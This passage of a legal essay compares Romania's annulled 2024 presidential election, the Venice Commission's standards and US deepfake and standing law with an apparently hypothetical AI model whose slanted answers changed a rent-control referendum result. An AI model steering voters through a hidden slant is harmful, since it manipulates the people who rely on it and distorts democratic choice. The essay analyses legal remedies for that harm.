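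*Romania* (2024), by the Polish research centre OSW, summarises the notes. They described a coordinated TikTok campaign whose reach suggested the involvement of a "state actor", and pointed indirectly to Russia. They also reported cyberattacks on election bodies, and said that a businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, had spent about €1 million promoting Georgescu on TikTok. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

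*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) sets out the court's reasoning. Material promoting Georgescu lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on electoral advertising, and he benefited from preferential treatment on social media. The court concluded that this had distorted the equality of the candidates and violated voters' right to be correctly informed. It also appealed to national sovereignty, which in its view depends on fair and transparent elections.

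The court treated the manipulation as an injury to the whole vote and did not try to identify the voters the campaign had misled. Its remedy cancelled the ballots of roughly seven million people who had chosen other candidates. This approach fits the view that citizens jointly hold a right to an honest election, while the appeal to sovereignty is closer to the idea that the people can be wronged as a single body.

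### What it should take to annul a vote

The Council of Europe asked its advisers on constitutional law, the Venice Commission, when a court may annul an election. The resulting *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) does not assess the Romanian decision, but others have judged that decision against the standards it sets. A court must clearly establish that serious irregularities took place and that they may have affected the result. Requiring proof that they did would be too strict. Many small irregularities can together justify annulment, because what matters is their effect on the result. European election law thus allows small effects to be added together more readily than the AI Act's ban does.

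The Venice Commission doubts that the form or content of candidates' campaign messages could justify annulling an election, since freedom of expression generally protects them. Hidden funding and unlabelled advertising are better grounds. A court must state its evidence precisely and may use classified intelligence only as background. When it acts on its own initiative, it must explain why it believes the irregularities may have changed the result.

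The Romanian decision looks weak by that last standard, because the court gave no estimate of how many votes the campaign had moved. Romanian law also appears to require that an effect on the result be more likely than not. The intelligence notes were no longer secret, but publishing an intelligence service's conclusions does not let outsiders check the evidence behind them.

The court could have made a stronger argument from the vote margins. Fewer than 3,000 votes separated the second and third candidates, so if the campaign had taken 3,000 more votes from the third candidate than from the second, it would have changed who faced Georgescu in the run-off. To put Georgescu himself in the run-off, the campaign would have needed a much larger effect, because he finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate.

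*Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, interprets the report as showing that the annulment violated several democratic standards. OSW also reports challenges to the annulment's legality, because the court reversed its own decision within four days and shortly before the run-off. The timing matters because voters need to trust that their votes are final. But a court can hardly be expected to ignore serious fraud that it discovers two days before a run-off.

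In March 2025, the European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint about the right to free elections because that right covers elections to the legislature, and Romania's president is not part of it. The court's *Q&A* (2025) stresses that it did not judge whether the election or its annulment was fair.

Romanian authorities then barred Georgescu from the new election. In May 2025, George Simion, a nationalist who had supported him, won the first round with about 41% of the vote but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. Simion's result is weak evidence that the TikTok campaign did not create most of the demand for such a candidate in 2024, because anger at the annulment may have won him votes.

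A court would probably have to let the result of the rent control referendum stand, because annulment normally requires a breach of the law, and the assistant's maker hid no spending and left no advertisement unlabelled. Judged by effect alone, the referendum would be a stronger case for annulment than Romania's election. Its figures show that the slant changed the result, whereas nobody knows whether the TikTok campaign changed Romania's.

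### Deepfakes and standing in the United States

More than two dozen American states have laws on election deepfakes. Most require a label on realistic fake images, audio or video of a candidate in the weeks or months before an election. Texas and Minnesota go further and ban certain deepfakes spread to injure a candidate or influence the result. Depending on the state, prosecutors, the person depicted or other candidates may be able to take legal action.

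These laws mostly avoid the problem of measuring influence because they don't require proof that a deepfake changed votes. Some have failed in court on free speech grounds. None would cover the rent control assistant, which gives accurate answers in its own name and doesn't imitate anyone.

A No voter who sued the assistant's maker in an American federal court would probably lose before the judge considered whether the company had done anything wrong. She would first need standing, which requires a concrete injury of her own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Federal courts usually refuse to hear a "generalized grievance", a complaint shared by citizens in general. In *Lance v. Coffman* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed four Colorado voters' challenge to their state's electoral districts because their only complaint was that the authorities had not followed the Constitution.

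The Court took a similar approach in *Gill v. Whitford* (2018), where Democratic voters argued that Wisconsin's electoral map weakened their party across the state. The Court held that a voter who complains that a map dilutes her vote must show an injury in her own district. The No voter's ballot was counted in full, and her complaint is that the assistant changed other people's votes.

Candidates can establish standing more easily than voters. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), the Supreme Court allowed a congressman to challenge the rules for counting ballots in his own race. But a referendum has no candidates who could bring such a challenge. State courts can set their own, sometimes looser, rules on standing, though the voter would still need to identify a law that the company had broken.

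The usual defence of the federal rule is that complaints everyone shares belong with elected politicians. That makes sense for a dispute about how to spend taxes, since voters can remove politicians who ignore them. It is much less convincing when the complaint is that somebody manipulated the election, because the politicians who would have to respond may owe their seats to the manipulation.

People can have standing to sue over an injury that many others share. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information that they said campaign finance law entitled them to see, even though many other voters also lacked it. Congress could similarly require AI companies to publish tests of how evenly their assistants treat ballot measures, and let any voter sue for missing results. A company could obey such a law without correcting a slant, but voters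 could at least find out about it before a referendum.
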